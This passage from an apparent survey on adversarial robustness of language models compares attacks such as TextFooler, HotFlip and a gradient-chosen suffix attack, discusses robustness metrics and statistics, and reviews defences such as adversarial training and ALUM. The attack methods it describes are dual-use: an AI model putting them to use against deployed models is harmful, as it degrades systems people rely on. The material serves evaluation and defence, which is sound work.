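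Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*. They used MedWeb, a set of short, tweet-style messages in which a model has to find reports of eight symptoms and illnesses. A symptom counts only if it is current, so a message about last week's fever should get a negative label. For their MedWeb checklist, they had GPT-5 rewrite messages so that the versions differ in one respect, such as whether the person has recovered fully or only partly. The checklist has 337 sets of nine messages.

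Their measure, flip accuracy, uses pairs in which one message should get a positive label and the other a negative one:

flip accuracy = (pairs with both messages labelled correctly) / (all pairs)

Flip accuracy is very different from flip rate, which counts every changed answer, right or wrong. A model that always gives the same answer has a flip accuracy of zero, and tossing a coin for each message gives 25%.

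Van Supranes and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the MedWeb training messages. The model reached an average F1 of 87.1 on the ordinary test set, but its flip accuracy on the checklist was only 34.2%. The table compares it with GPT-4.1, which received instructions but no fine-tuning.

| Difference between the two messages | RoBERTa-large | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom stated directly, or absent | 83.8% | 91.2% |
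| Symptom implied, or absent | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Partly or fully recovered | 7.7% | 96.1% |
| Within the last 24 hours, or earlier | 5.9% | 95.1% |
| Doubtful, or purely hypothetical | 12.7% | 86.7% |

RoBERTa-large did much worse than a coin toss on recovery, timing and uncertainty, most likely because it usually gives both messages the same label. It seems to have learned little beyond spotting symptom words. GPT-4.1 did far better on the checklist but had an F1 of only 77.6 on the ordinary test set, so the models rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

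The checklist's results seem to generalise beyond its own messages. Van Supranes and colleagues tested twelve methods on 200 posts adapted from other datasets. The methods' ranks on those posts correlated strongly with their ranks on the checklist (0.81) but had almost no correlation with their ranks on the ordinary test set (−0.04), although twelve methods are too few for a firm conclusion. The results for uncertainty are less reliable than those for recovery. When two reviewers checked 100 texts for each attribute, both recognised the intended recovery status in 98 but the intended degree of uncertainty in only 74.

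### Attack budgets

An attack's budget sets how many words it may change, how similar the new text must be to the original, and how many times it may query the model. Attacks with the same name can have very different budgets, as the TextFooler results show.

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | MedNLI, clinical inference | 85.6% | 68.5% | 20.0% |
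| BERT | SICK, everyday inference | 86.9% | 20.8% | 76.1% |
| BERT | SST-2, film reviews | 92.1% | 6.3% | 93.1% |

The contrast between MedNLI and SST-2 could partly come from the difference between inference and sentiment tasks. SICK is a fairer comparison because it is also an inference task, and BERT's clean accuracy on it is close to BioBERT's on MedNLI. BERT's relative drop is still almost four times as large. However, Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler with the default settings of the TextAttack software library, while Moradi and Samwald used their biomedical version. The table therefore can't show that BioBERT is more robust than BERT, which would require attacking both models on the same task with the same settings.

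A single budget also gives an incomplete picture of one model. When Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added more and more typos to test questions, the accuracy of two large open-weight models fell fairly steadily. Adding more blank spaces or new lines at the start and end made little difference. Yadav and colleagues measured the relative drop with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of characters altered, and added up the results to approximate the area under the curve:

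area ≈ Σ D(r) · Δr

where r is the share of text altered and Δr is the step between levels. The full curve is more informative than the area, because a model that copes well with a few typos may do badly with many.

### Fixed and rebuilt attacks

Araujo and colleagues used fixed test sets, while Moradi and Samwald rebuilt the attack for each model. A rebuilt attack's result also depends on how well the search works against that model.

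Yadav and colleagues give an example of this problem. They compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two conventional models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. One of their attacks used gradients to choose a short string of text to add to each question. It severely reduced the performance of both conventional models but had almost no effect on the diffusion models. Under ordinary noise, however, Dream was no more robust than Qwen2.5.

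The diffusion models' gradients were large but inconsistent from one step to the next, so they guided the search poorly. A different search might have found errors that this one missed, so Yadav and colleagues claim resistance only to short attacks of this type. The same caution applies to HotFlip and white-box TextBugger, which also depend on gradients. A low drop under either could mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poorly suited to it. Testing the model on a fixed set of typos would help distinguish these explanations.

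### Averaging over tasks

Researchers often average over tasks to give each model a single figure. They can calculate a relative drop for each task and average the results, or average the accuracies first and calculate one drop. The second method gives more weight to tasks with high clean accuracy:

(Σ A_i − Σ A'_i) / Σ A_i = Σ w_i D_i, with w_i = A_i / Σ A_i

Here A_i and A'_i are the clean and after-attack accuracies on task i, and D_i is the relative drop. The weights differ between models, which can reverse a comparison. The table uses Yadav and colleagues' results for Dream and Qwen2.5 under noise, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

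| Model | Trivia | Mathematics | Science | Average of the three drops | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 34.5% | 37.4% | 20.4% | 30.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 31.5% | 20.0% | 28.3% | 26.8% |

Qwen2.5 has a smaller relative drop than Dream on every task, but a larger relative drop in average accuracy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because the relative drop in average accuracy weights each task by the model's clean accuracy on it. Dream's clean accuracy was about 20% on trivia and mathematics and 81.5% on science, so science makes up two-thirds of its weighted average, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5. Both models lost least on science, so this heavier weight makes Dream's overall drop smaller. Averaging the relative drops with equal weights avoids the paradox, but a task with a very low clean score can then distort the result.

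Any average can also hide one severe failure. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, therefore reports each model's largest drop. It also reports the share of its 133 image alterations that lower the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p measured on n items, the standard error is

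√( p(1 − p) / n )

BioBERT's 64.0% accuracy on the 1,422 altered MedNLI pairs has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either way. If the attack program altered only the pairs that BioBERT originally got right, the relative drop of 25.2% has a similar margin.

Under the same attack, Bio-ClinicalBERT scored 67.2%, which is 3.2 points more. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the margin for the difference would be about 3.5 points, so the gap could be chance. But both attacks started from the same 1,422 pairs, and a paired test can use this. McNemar's test considers only the items on which the two models differ. If n₁ is the number that only Bio-ClinicalBERT gets right and n₂ the number that only BioBERT gets right, the test statistic is

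(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here n₁ − n₂ is 46. If the models differed on 200 pairs, the statistic would be 10.6, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If they differed on 700, it would be 3.0, which is not significant. Moradi and Samwald's tables don't include this count, so readers can't tell which case applies.

McNemar's test compares two accuracies. To compare two relative drops, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. A program randomly draws items from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It keeps together each item's results for both models, before and after the alteration, and calculates the difference between the two relative drops. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% confidence interval. Using a test of this kind, Yadav and colleagues found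 that Dream's disadvantage against Qwen2.5 was significant in mathematics, but not in trivia or science.

Testing several altered versions of each item makes the estimate more precise, because the result depends less on where a particular typo happened to fall. *Position* (2025) tested seven small models on 20 rewordings of each question and got clearly narrower error bars than with the original questions. Rewording can't replace a larger test set, though, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from sampling only some of the possible questions.

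### Whether robustness follows from performance

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on how well a model has mastered a task, and that researchers could therefore spend less effort measuring it separately. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets, and measured consistency as the share of items on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across all combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency was between 81% and 94%. Consistency would have been between 33% and 54% if the errors had fallen at random in each version.

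That last comparison is weaker than it looks because models tend to make errors on the same difficult items each time. Almost any model should therefore be more consistent than random errors would imply.

The 92.4% figure also helps little in choosing between models. Much of it probably reflects differences between datasets, whose average scores ranged from 45% to 97%, but someone choosing a model usually has one task in mind. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, two versions of GPT-OSS were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

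Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used only mild changes, such as paraphrases and extra characters, and say that their conclusion may not extend to strong attacks. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't. BERT's accuracy at judging whether sentences are subjective fell from 97.4% to 25.3% under the TextFooler attack. On SST-2, two BERT models with different defences had clean accuracies of 91.7% and 90.9%, but their accuracies after attack were 4.1% and 30.4%.

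Even for milder changes, original accuracy is an imperfect predictor of the drop. *None of the Others* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in which "none of the other answers" replaced the correct option. Models with higher original accuracy generally lost less, but the correlation was not statistically significant on the English version of MMLU.

### How far rankings survive

Romanou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that average performance is not enough to infer robustness. They gave models many versions of each test question and divided the variation in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. If a model is right on a share q of the versions of a question, and on a share p of all versions of all questions, its brittleness on one benchmark is

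brittleness = average of q(1 − q) / p(1 − p)

This was about one-half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Guessing may account for some of this brittleness. A model that guessed at random on every question would have a brittleness close to 1, because no question would be harder for it than another. Brittleness was high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Unstable guesses on hard questions are a more likely explanation than the one Romanou and colleagues suggest, which is that models have already reached similar levels of competence there. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models they tested, scored only 46% on GPQA in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiment. Unstable guesses would also fit Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' argument.

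The evidence on rankings is more directly useful. A single kind of alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Depending on the alteration, the average rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.63 to 0.96. With six models, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / 210

where d is the number of places each model moves. If two neighbours swap places, it is 0.94. If one model falls three places, it is 0.66. So some alterations barely affected the ranking, while quotation marks or new lines around the question changed it considerably. This kind of padding affected models very unevenly. At worst it cost Llama 3.1 8B an average of 21.6 points, but Qwen3-32B only 5.4.

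Larger comparisons have found more stable rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.997 between 47 public models' scores on original and paraphrased questions, with no model moving more than three places. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions, but that rankings stayed largely the same.

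These findings are compatible because an alteration changes the order of two models only if the difference between their drops is larger than the gap between their clean scores. Paraphrases cause similar drops in most models, and a leaderboard of 47 models includes many wide gaps. On a clinical test by Kostić and colleagues, where models give free-form answers about patients, many scores were close. GPT-5-Nano scored 37.4 out of 50 on the original questions and Qwen3-235B scored 37.3, but when synonyms replaced words in the questions, GPT-5-Nano fell to 35.5 and Qwen3-235B to 37.0.

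The biomedical BERT-style models are also close in accuracy, so their rankings change easily. On MedNLI, the four models that Moradi and Samwald tested had clean accuracies within three points of each other. TextFooler and HotFlip's misspellings each made the same two changes to their order, with Bio-ClinicalBERT overtaking BioMed-RoBERTa and SciBERT overtaking BioBERT.

### What a fair comparison should report

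For each model and task, readers need enough detail to calculate the measures themselves and judge whether the difference could be chance:

- **Scores:** the clean and after-attack scores, the number of items and the accuracy expected from guessing. Readers also need to know which kind of drop is meant, since *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) allows "accuracy drop" to be either an absolute or a percentage difference.
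- **Individual changes:** how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds a count of changes in both directions to the relative drop for this reason.
- **The attack:** its settings and limits, the results at several strengths, and whether every model received the same altered texts.
- **Uncertainty:** a paired confidence interval for the difference between models, and the variation between fine-tuning runs.
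- **Sensitivity:** a separate test with edits that should change the answer.

The relative drop is most reliable for comparing models with nearly equal clean scores, such as two copies of BioBERT trained in different ways, because the absolute drop and the after-attack score then give the same ranking. If the clean scores differ, accuracy on the kind of altered text expected in practice matters more than the relative drop when choosing a model for practical use.

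## Training on altered text

The simplest defence is to add altered copies of the training texts to the training set, keeping their original labels. Researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the combined set and test it on both clean and altered text. Both scores matter because a fall in clean accuracy can also shrink the relative drop.

### Typos and synonyms

In 2021 Araujo and colleagues retrained their models on the original texts plus one copy altered with keyboard errors, swapped letters or synonyms. They tested each retrained model only on the kind of alteration it had trained on. The table shows relative drops in F1 before and after retraining, averaged over the four test sets. The drops after retraining are measured from the retrained model's own score on unaltered text.

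| Model | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 38.8% → 7.5% | 33.3% → 4.8% | 31.2% → 1.1% |
| BlueBERT | 47.7% → 11.9% | 35.7% → 11.9% | 30.3% → 0.4% |
| BioELMo | 16.4% → 7.8% | 33.1% → 13.5% | 29.7% → 2.3% |
| Biomedical word2vec | 73.7% → 45.9% | 72.9% → 30.0% | 32.9% → −0.1% |

Araujo and colleagues report average drops after retraining of 21.2% for keyboard errors, 15.8% for swapped letters and 0.8% for synonyms. The word2vec models raise the first two averages, which therefore understate how well typo training worked for BERT-style models. BioBERT recovered most of its loss under all three alterations.

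Synonym training may have worked so well because the test was easy. The program looks up the closest term in UMLS, so a disease that occurs in both the training and the test set probably gets the same new name in both. A model can learn in training that "heart conduction disorder" is a disease. Typos are random, and a word like "warfarin" can be misspelled in dozens of ways, so the model has to handle misspellings that weren't in the training data. Taking the test synonyms from a different database would make the comparison fairer.

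BlueBERT's F1 for chemicals in text with swapped letters fell from 70.8 to 65.6 after training on swapped letters. BioBERT's score on the same test rose from 63.5 to 89.9, so an error in BlueBERT's figures seems more likely than a real effect. Without that test set, BlueBERT's average drop for swapped letters after retraining would be 6.9%.

### Misspellings and word replacements from attacks

Moradi and Samwald applied their attacks to the training texts and fine-tuned three new copies of each model for each task. They trained one copy on the original texts plus versions with misspellings, one on the originals plus versions with replaced words, and one on the originals plus both. They tested every copy on the altered test texts from all the attacks together. Averaged over the three copies, scores rose by 11.3 points on altered text and 2.4 points on clean text, which reduced the relative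 drop from 22.8% to 12.4%. The table averages the scores over all four models and five tasks.

| Added to the training set | Clean score | Score on altered text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.8 | 67.7 | 22.8% |
| Misspellings | 89.1 | 79.3 | 11.0% |
| Word replacements | 90.5 | 76.9 | 15.0% |
| Both | 91.1 | 80.9 | 11.1% |

Training on both is a better choice than training on misspellings alone. It led to higher scores on clean text and on altered text, although the relative drop was marginally larger.

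### Old examples and new attacks

An attack program tailors its examples to one fine-tuned model, so the old examples may fail against a retrained model even if a new search would succeed just as often.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, the film-review sentences, and used TextFooler to reduce its accuracy from 92.0% to 5.7%. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same unaltered data, changing only the random seed. The new copy scored 45.4% on the adversarial examples made against the first copy, but 3.5% when they ran TextFooler against it directly. On longer film reviews, the corresponding scores were 76.6% and 1.6%.

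Moradi and Samwald don't say whether they reran their attacks against the retrained models. They describe testing the retrained models on the "adversarial samples generated by all the attack methods", which suggests that they reused the examples made for the original models.

The attacks lowered the accuracy of Moradi and Samwald's models by 20.0 points on average, and retraining recovered 11.3 of those points, or 56%. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, a new random seed alone recovered between 35% and 79% of the lost accuracy on old examples. If Moradi and Samwald did reuse their examples, the altered training texts may have contributed little to the improvement. The comparison is loose, because Moradi and Samwald's attacks were much milder and their tasks were different. This problem doesn't affect the 2.4-point gain on clean text, which doesn't depend on any attack, or the results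 of Araujo and colleagues, who made their test sets without using a model.

Si and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining on adversarial examples, with new attacks each time. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose only from 3.0% to 9.0%, and its relative drop fell from 97% to 90%. They conclude that this kind of training is ineffective against new attacks, but it helped more in their tests on news topics, where RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 25.5% to 44.6% and its relative drop fell from 73% to 53%.

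They got larger gains by also training on blends of two examples. The program takes the model's internal vectors for two training texts, x_i and x_j, and mixes both the vectors and the labels in the same proportion:

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

This gives the model many more training points than the attack program could produce as text. On the longer film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy under attack by TextFooler rose from 6.4% to as much as 51.8%.

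### Stopping the attack early

The best clinical evidence with new attacks comes from *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned BioBERT to sort 3,140 patient notes into 18 medical specialties. When they added TextFooler's adversarial examples to the training set, accuracy on clean notes fell from 73.0% to 72.1%.

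They therefore stopped each attack before it succeeded. Their program replaces three words at a time with synonyms and keeps the altered note if the model's confidence in the correct specialty has fallen but its answer hasn't changed. It discards notes that do change the answer, because Zhang and colleagues think training on them pushes the model's decision boundary away from the true one. The discarded notes are also probably more likely to have changed in meaning, and training on those would teach the model wrong labels.

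The full method also adds a layer that adjusts the model's answer based on the nouns typical of each specialty. Clean accuracy rose to 87.7%. The table shows accuracy under four attacks, each limited to changing 10% of the words. BERT-Attack replaces words with BERT's predictions.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Relative drop | Accuracy after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 20.1% | 72% | 65.7% | 25% |
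| DeepWordBug | 37.4% | 49% | 59.6% | 32% |
| TextBugger | 40.6% | 44% | 66.0% | 25% |
| BERT-Attack | 17.2% | 76% | 40.9% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues also report attack success rates, which differ from the relative drops by less than 1.5 points. The two measures should agree when the attack runs against the model being tested, so the team very probably reran the attacks. The improvement against DeepWordBug's misspellings suggests that training on synonyms gave some protection against typos. Zhang and colleagues attacked only the full method, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the altered notes from that of the noun layer.

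### Hiding the names of diseases and drugs

Ming and colleagues altered their training texts differently, by removing some of the topic words, because their publication-type classifier had partly learned to predict a study's design from its topic.

The dataset has 166,192 articles, of which 116,368 were for training, 16,619 for tuning the settings and 33,205 for testing. A program called MetaMap found the names of chemicals, body parts, disorders, genes, places and bodily functions. In half of the training articles, Ming and colleagues replaced each name with a marker for its type, such as "chemical" or "disorder", a method called entity masking. The other half and the test articles kept the original names.

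They also tried domain-adversarial training, which penalises the model for encoding an article's topic. The table shows micro-averaged F1 on clean text and in the harshest test, which replaced every such name and changed random words.

| Training method | Clean F1 | F1 on altered text | Relative drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 57.3 | 14.2% | 25.4% |
| Masking | 66.8 | 60.1 | 10.0% | 20.6% |
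| Domain-adversarial | 67.1 | 57.6 | 14.2% | 25.3% |
| Both | 67.1 | 60.4 | 10.0% | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness. Domain-adversarial training alone leaves the relative accuracy drop unchanged, and adding it to masking lowers the attack success rate by only 0.6 points while raising the training time from about 11 hours to 20.

The attack success rate alone could be misleading here because it counts only the correct labels that the classifier loses. A classifier that assigns labels more freely tends to lose fewer of them, and the combined method does assign more. On clean text, its recall rose from 65.8% to 69.1% while its precision fell from 67.7% to 65.2%. However, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all cut-offs, had a relative drop of 10.4% with the combined method and 13.5% with ordinary training, so most of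 the improvement seems to be real.

This is a harder test than Araujo and colleagues' retraining, because the model trained on markers and was then tested on unfamiliar names. The test set was also the same for every method and didn't depend on any model's errors. But the benefit was small for mild changes, and all four methods lost similar amounts when only 30% of the names were replaced with synonyms.

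Masking names in every training article, rather than half of them, lowered F1 to 66.1 on clean text and 59.1 on altered text. Real names were then absent from fine-tuning but still appeared in the test. Masking names in 30% of the articles worked about as well as masking them in 50%.

The effect also depended on the type of study. Masking cut the loss in F1 from 19.2 points to 10.1 for randomised controlled trials, and from 10.2 points to 7.0 for case-control studies. Case reports remained fragile under every method, possibly because their abstracts rarely name the study type. Phrases such as "a 45-year-old man" are strong clues that an article describes one patient, and altering or hiding them removes useful information.

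Ming and colleagues used a standard tool, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), to make the random word changes in the test, and they assume that the correct labels stay the same. This is a weakness, because deleting the word "randomized" could remove the only evidence for a label. *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications*, a study of PubMedBERT, reports that sentences altered by EDA did not keep their meaning. Some of the remaining accuracy drop may therefore come from test texts whose labels are no longer correct. Ming and colleagues also tested only one encoder, SPECTER2.

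### Gradient reversal

Domain-adversarial training uses a network in which an encoder turns the article into a vector, and two classifiers use that vector, one to predict the publication type and the other to predict the topic. Ming and colleagues represented topics by 53 subject headings, such as "Animals" and "Cardiovascular Diseases", and left out groups of headings that could reveal the study design.

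Training adjusts each classifier to reduce its own errors. The encoder receives corrections from both, but a gradient reversal layer changes the sign of the correction from the topic classifier. If θ stands for the encoder's parameters, L_type and L_topic for the two losses, and η for the step size, each step is

θ ← θ − η(∂L_type/∂θ − λ · ∂L_topic/∂θ)

Without the second minus sign, the encoder would become better at representing topics. With it, each step makes the topic harder to predict from the vector while keeping the publication type easy to predict. The strength λ grows during training:

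λ(p) = 0.5 × (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

where p is the share of training completed. It starts at 0, reaches 0.23 after a tenth of the training and 0.49 by the halfway point. The topic classifier therefore has some time to learn before its reversed corrections have much effect.

"Adversarial" here refers to the opposing objectives of the encoder and the topic classifier. The method uses no attacks or altered text, whereas adversarial training usually means training on such text.

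It is unclear why the method gave so little protection, but the 53 broad headings may be too coarse. A vector might not reveal that an article is about heart disease but still depend on the name of a particular drug. The method can also remove information that the classifier needs. In one example, the ordinary classifier correctly labelled a study of pigs as a veterinary randomised trial, with a probability of 0.56. After training with masking and gradient reversal, the probability fell to 0.495 and the classifier missed the label, probably because "Animals" was one of the topics to suppress.

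### The cost in clean accuracy

Researchers often describe a trade-off in which a model that resists altered text does worse on ordinary text. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that altering the training text improved robustness more, while perturbing the model's word vectors improved performance on new, unaltered text more. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a study of biomedical information extraction, argues that robustness and performance on unaltered text can improve together in language tasks, unlike in computer vision.

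In the biomedical studies, training on altered text mostly caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean text. Araujo and colleagues (2021) retrained BioBERT, and its clean F1 fell by 0.5 points on average and by 2.3 points at worst. Ming and colleagues found no loss with masking and a gain of 0.3 points with the combined method. They report that all three of their methods beat ordinary training significantly on clean text (p < 0.001), including masking, whose F1 rounds to 66.8, the same as ordinary training. That p-value overstates the certainty because it comes from a t-test on 1,000 random resamples of the same articles, so it shrinks as the number of resamples grows, even though no new articles are added.

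Large gains on clean text may come more from the amount of training data than from adversarial examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained BioBERT on extra text with words replaced by random synonyms, without using an attack, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 80.3%. Their dataset was small and very uneven, so almost any sensible extra data would probably have helped. In the PubMedBERT study of trial reports, extra data improved a basic version of the model but not the best one.

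A shortage of training data is a less convincing explanation for Moradi and Samwald's gains, because PubMed-RCT already had 190,000 abstracts for training and BioBERT's clean score on it still rose from 92.4 to 94.6 with both kinds of altered text. Moradi and Samwald report no repeated runs, so this result needs replication.

Training on altered text did the clearest harm in the 2020 study by Araujo and colleagues, on the small BIOSSES set of sentence pairs. After training on swapped letters, the PubMed-only BlueBERT's correlation with human ratings fell from 82.9 to 56.6 on clean text and barely changed on text with swapped letters, from 76.5 to 77.5. The relative drop went from 7.7% to −37%, an apparent improvement that comes almost entirely from the damage to the clean score. Measured against the original model's clean score, the drop improved only from 7.7% to 6.5%.

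The mix of clean and altered text also affects the trade-off between accuracy on each. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) tested a small general-language model on questions about passages to which an attack had added a misleading sentence. Training sets with 10% or 20% adversarial examples gave the best balance. At 30% and above, performance collapsed, apparently because the model had learned the quirks of that one attack. Wang and colleagues found that adding more altered copies of each SST-2 sentence reduced BERT's average relative drop, but that the benefit levelled off once the training set was four or five times its original size.

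### Unfamiliar kinds of alteration

Training on one alteration is of limited use if it protects only against that alteration. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) points out that most earlier studies tested retrained models only against the attack used in training. Araujo and colleagues' retraining has the same limitation.

In Moradi and Samwald's results, some protection seems to carry over from one kind of alteration to another. Training on misspellings alone raised the average score by 11.6 points on a test set that was half misspellings and half word replacements. If the whole gain had come from the misspelled half, scores there would have risen by 23 points to about 90, which is higher than the same models' score of 89.1 on clean text. Scores on word replacements therefore almost certainly improved too. The doubt about reused examples also applies here, since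 any retraining could have raised scores on both halves.

Studies outside medicine have tested this more directly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a BERT spam filter trained on a few kinds of alteration with one trained on all of them. The first filter was at most 2.3 points worse than the second against five unseen attacks similar to those in its training, but 4.0 points worse against reordering and 19.8 points worse against characters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise reports that training on word swaps does not reliably protect against inserted content.

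Training on many kinds of alteration at once helps to some extent. In *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla text, models trained on every type of attack were more robust against each one than models trained on a single type. But the strongest attack, BAE, still succeeded 51.7% of the time, down from 56.2% with training on a single type.

For clinical notes, the altered training texts should therefore contain the kinds of changes expected in practice. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes using language models, guided by expert knowledge, to write altered notes that keep the medical content. The method is meant to help clinical models handle notes that differ from their training data, which is a broader problem than typos or synonyms.

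## Adversarial training on word vectors, in fine-tuning and pre-training

Researchers can alter the vectors that a model uses to represent the training texts, instead of altering the texts themselves. They don't need an attack program or a list of synonyms, because the model's gradient shows which change would do the most harm. The method often raises clean accuracy a little, but its protection against altered words is less certain.

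### Why vectors can change slightly and words can't

In its most basic numerical form, a token (a word or part of a word) is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Changing the 1 to 0.99 gives a list that represents no token, so the smallest valid change is to swap in a different token. Images allow much smaller changes, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter and still be valid.

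In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore changed the word's vector rather than the word itself. Each number in a vector can take any value, so the training program can add a small amount to it, and the rest of the network processes the result as usual.

The direction of the change matters a great deal. Suppose a vector has only two numbers and the gradient g of the loss is (3, 4). The most harmful change of length 0.1 is

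0.1 × g/‖g‖ = (0.06, 0.08)

which raises the loss by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A change of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.08, −0.06), has almost no effect. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every random change is close to a right angle with the gradient. For 768 numbers, a random change typically has about 3% of the effect of the worst one, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. In Miyato and colleagues' tests on film reviews, training with adversarial changes always gave better accuracy than training with random ones.

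Miyato and colleagues recommended this method only for making classifiers more accurate on new text. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a changed vector corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably can't access the model's vectors.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst small change:

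min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x stands for the word vectors of a training text, y for its label, f for the model and L for the loss. The change δ has length at most ε. The inner part finds the δ that raises the loss most for each text, and the outer part adjusts the model to lower the loss under that change. When ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image recognition, approximates it in K small steps:

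δ ← Π(δ + α · g/‖g‖)

Each step moves δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is then longer than ε, the projection Π shortens it to length ε. Every step needs a forward pass to calculate the loss and a backward pass to calculate the gradient, which makes training several times slower.

A backward pass can give the gradient for the model's parameters as well as for δ with almost no extra computation, but PGD uses the parameter gradient only from the final δ. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the parameter gradients from all K steps and then updates the model once, so the model in effect trains on K differently changed copies of each text. The aim was again clean accuracy, and FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of general-language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of a large RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8.

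### One training step in ALUM

ALUM applies the idea to pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for any change in the model's output near each input:

min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x; θ), y) + α · max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

The penalty compares the model's output for the changed vectors with its output for the original ones, not with the label. Here α is a weight, not a step size. Miyato and colleagues had used a similar penalty to train on unlabelled text.

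This suits pre-training because more than one word often fits in place of the hidden word. In "She took [hidden word] for her headache", both "aspirin" and "ibuprofen" fit. Training the model to predict "aspirin" under every small change would treat "ibuprofen" as an error, whereas the penalty depends only on how much the small change alters the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning.

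One training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the model on the original vectors, then adds tiny random numbers to them and runs it again. The random start is necessary because with δ = 0 the two outputs are identical, and the gradient of their difference is zero.
2. A backward pass shows how to alter δ so that the outputs differ more. The program moves δ that way and cuts each of its numbers back to the allowed range.
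3. The program runs the model with the new δ and adds the weighted penalty to the ordinary loss. A second backward pass gives the gradient for updating the parameters.

An adversarial step in ALUM takes three forward passes and two backward passes, compared with one of each in an ordinary step. Liu and colleagues report that it takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than an ordinary step, by which they probably mean about 2.5 times as long. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, the ratio is 7 to 3, or about 2.3. They also say that training ALUM for 500,000 ordinary steps and 500,000 adversarial ones took about as long as 1.6 million ordinary steps, which implies that each adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one.

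### ALUM's results in 2020

The 1.6-million-step model is a useful control because any model may improve with more computing time. The table shows F1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage. The relative drops are approximate because the two test sets don't contain exactly the same questions.

| Pre-training of BERT | SQuAD | With misleading sentence | Relative drop |
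|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 54.0 | 39% |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 56.2 | 37% |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 60.4 | 33% |

ALUM also did better on two other difficult test sets, ANLI (inference problems that people wrote to fool models) and HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a text). All of these tests use general language, and none of them misspells words or replaces words with synonyms, so they measure a different kind of robustness from the kind that TextFooler and HotFlip test.

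Liu and colleagues measured only clean F1 on biomedical text, using three entity recognition datasets. F1 rose on all three, although the model had been trained only on Wikipedia. They left the 1.6-million-step control out of this comparison. The extra steps alone had produced between a quarter and a half of the gain on SQuAD and general inference, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain here either.

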